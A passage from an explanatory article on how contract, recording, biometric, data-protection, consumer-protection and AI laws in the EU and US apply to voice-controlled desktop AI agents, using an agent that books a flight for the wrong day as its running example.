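The general law of mistake is unlikely to help much. It can release a person from a contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, but a ticket for the wrong day looks like any other order to the airline. The airline's review page also weakens the traveller's position, because the comments treat a confirmation screen as a chance to correct an error, and the rule they explain does not cover sites that offer one. When an agent does the booking, the traveller may never see that screen.

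A separate US rule may be more useful for new tickets. If the flight is at least a week away, airlines must either hold the fare for 24 hours or let the customer cancel without penalty within 24 hours. The rule may not cover changes to an existing booking.

The traveller could also try to recover the money from the agent's developer. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that developers use contract terms to disclaim responsibility, but that courts might refuse to enforce a term that puts all of it on the user. A new EU product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows compensation for the destruction of personal data, which could include a wiped home folder, but not for a purely financial loss such as the price of an unwanted ticket.

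### Bystanders and voiceprints

US federal law generally allows someone to record a conversation if one party to it consents. California and several other states require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, and in Germany, recording a person's private speech without permission can be a crime. A user on a video call is a party to the conversation, so federal law would usually let them record it. But they aren't a party when two colleagues talk at the next desk, so their consent doesn't cover that conversation. These laws mainly target deliberate recording, so accidentally capturing a few stray words probably doesn't break them. Leaving an agent listening all day in a shared office would be harder to defend.

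The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to OpenAI and to employers, but not to purely private activities at home. An employer that records spoken instructions needs a legal basis, must tell people about the recording, and may not keep it longer than necessary. Employees' consent is usually a weak basis because they may not feel free to refuse.

Under the GDPR, a voice recording normally becomes biometric data only when software processes it in a way that can identify the speaker, for example by making a voiceprint. Using a voiceprint to identify someone generally requires their explicit consent. In Illinois, the Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a voiceprint. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

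If a developer uses speaker recognition so that an agent obeys only its user, the system has to analyse a colleague's voice to reject their "just cancel it", and the colleague has never agreed to that. The developer could reduce this problem by comparing voices on the device and deleting the result immediately, though this might not satisfy every law. Push-to-talk and approval by fingerprint on the user's own phone raise fewer problems with bystanders.

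The AI Act also bans systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer therefore couldn't use a voice agent to score how stressed or angry its staff sound.

### Decisions about other people

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions made with the person's explicit consent, but the person can then usually ask for a human to review the decision. The article would apply to an agent that rejects a job applicant or refuses someone credit on a company's behalf, but not normally to one that chooses its own user's flight.

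Such a decision may still fall under Article 22 even if an employee clicks "Approve". In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. Similarly, an employee who approves an agent's rejections without reading them adds little human judgment.

### US enforcement and state laws

No US federal law specifically requires a desktop agent to ask before it acts, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company promised that its agent always asks before making a purchase, and the agent bought something without asking, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive.

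The FTC has dealt with purchases that an account holder didn't knowingly approve. In 2014, Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million to settle an FTC complaint about children's purchases in mobile apps. According to the FTC, Apple hadn't told parents that entering their password opened a 15-minute window in which a child could buy more without further approval. An agent that treats one approved payment as permission for later ones could raise the same problem. Developers therefore have a good reason to explain how long an approval lasts, but the case doesn't establish how they should design the confirmation.

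California's and New York's frontier-AI laws address catastrophic risks and do not regulate how an agent confirms a flight booking on a user's desktop. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. It focuses on risks such as an incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar aims.

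### Official standards for agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the more basic problem of how a computer system can tell which agent is using it and what that agent may do. In February, it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that can enter their systems with little supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The proposed project would adapt the methods companies already use to manage access for people and software.

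The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the listing for a 10 November conference talk on the feedback and NIST's next steps. The paper creates no legal duties and covers organisations' systems, not home computers, but a standard based on it could also help the traveller. At present, an agent that uses the traveller's login looks like the traveller to the airline. If the agent had its own identity and a limited authorisation, the airline could let it search for flights but refuse a purchase above an agreed price.

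### Where the duties fall

| | Developer | Employer | User at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, already in force | Disclose that the agent is AI, mark synthetic speech, protect personal data | Support AI literacy, protect personal data, follow recording laws | Follow recording laws |
| EU, high-risk uses from December 2027 | Build in logging, human oversight and a way to stop | Assign trained people, monitor use, keep logs, tell workers | None as a deployer |
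| United States | Avoid unfair or deceptive practices; publish safety frameworks if covered by state law | Follow state recording and biometric laws | Follow recording laws; usually bound by the agent's contracts |

The laws in this table leave out much of the everyday oversight of a desktop agent. None of them lists which desktop actions a person must confirm or requires the agent to read back the date of a flight. They also don't specify whether "stop" applies to one agent or all of them, how quickly the agents must respond, or how long permission to use an application should last. Developers decide these things, and employers can add their own rules.

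The logging rules leave a similar gap, because a company could keep six months of logs for a high-risk system and still be unable to connect a spoken request with the approval and the final action. The law also doesn't require a voice model to relay corrections accurately to the worker agent. If the traveller says "no, Wednesday" and the agent buys a Tuesday ticket, the airline may have a valid contract, the bank may have a valid authentication, and the developer may have met all its duties under the AI Act.
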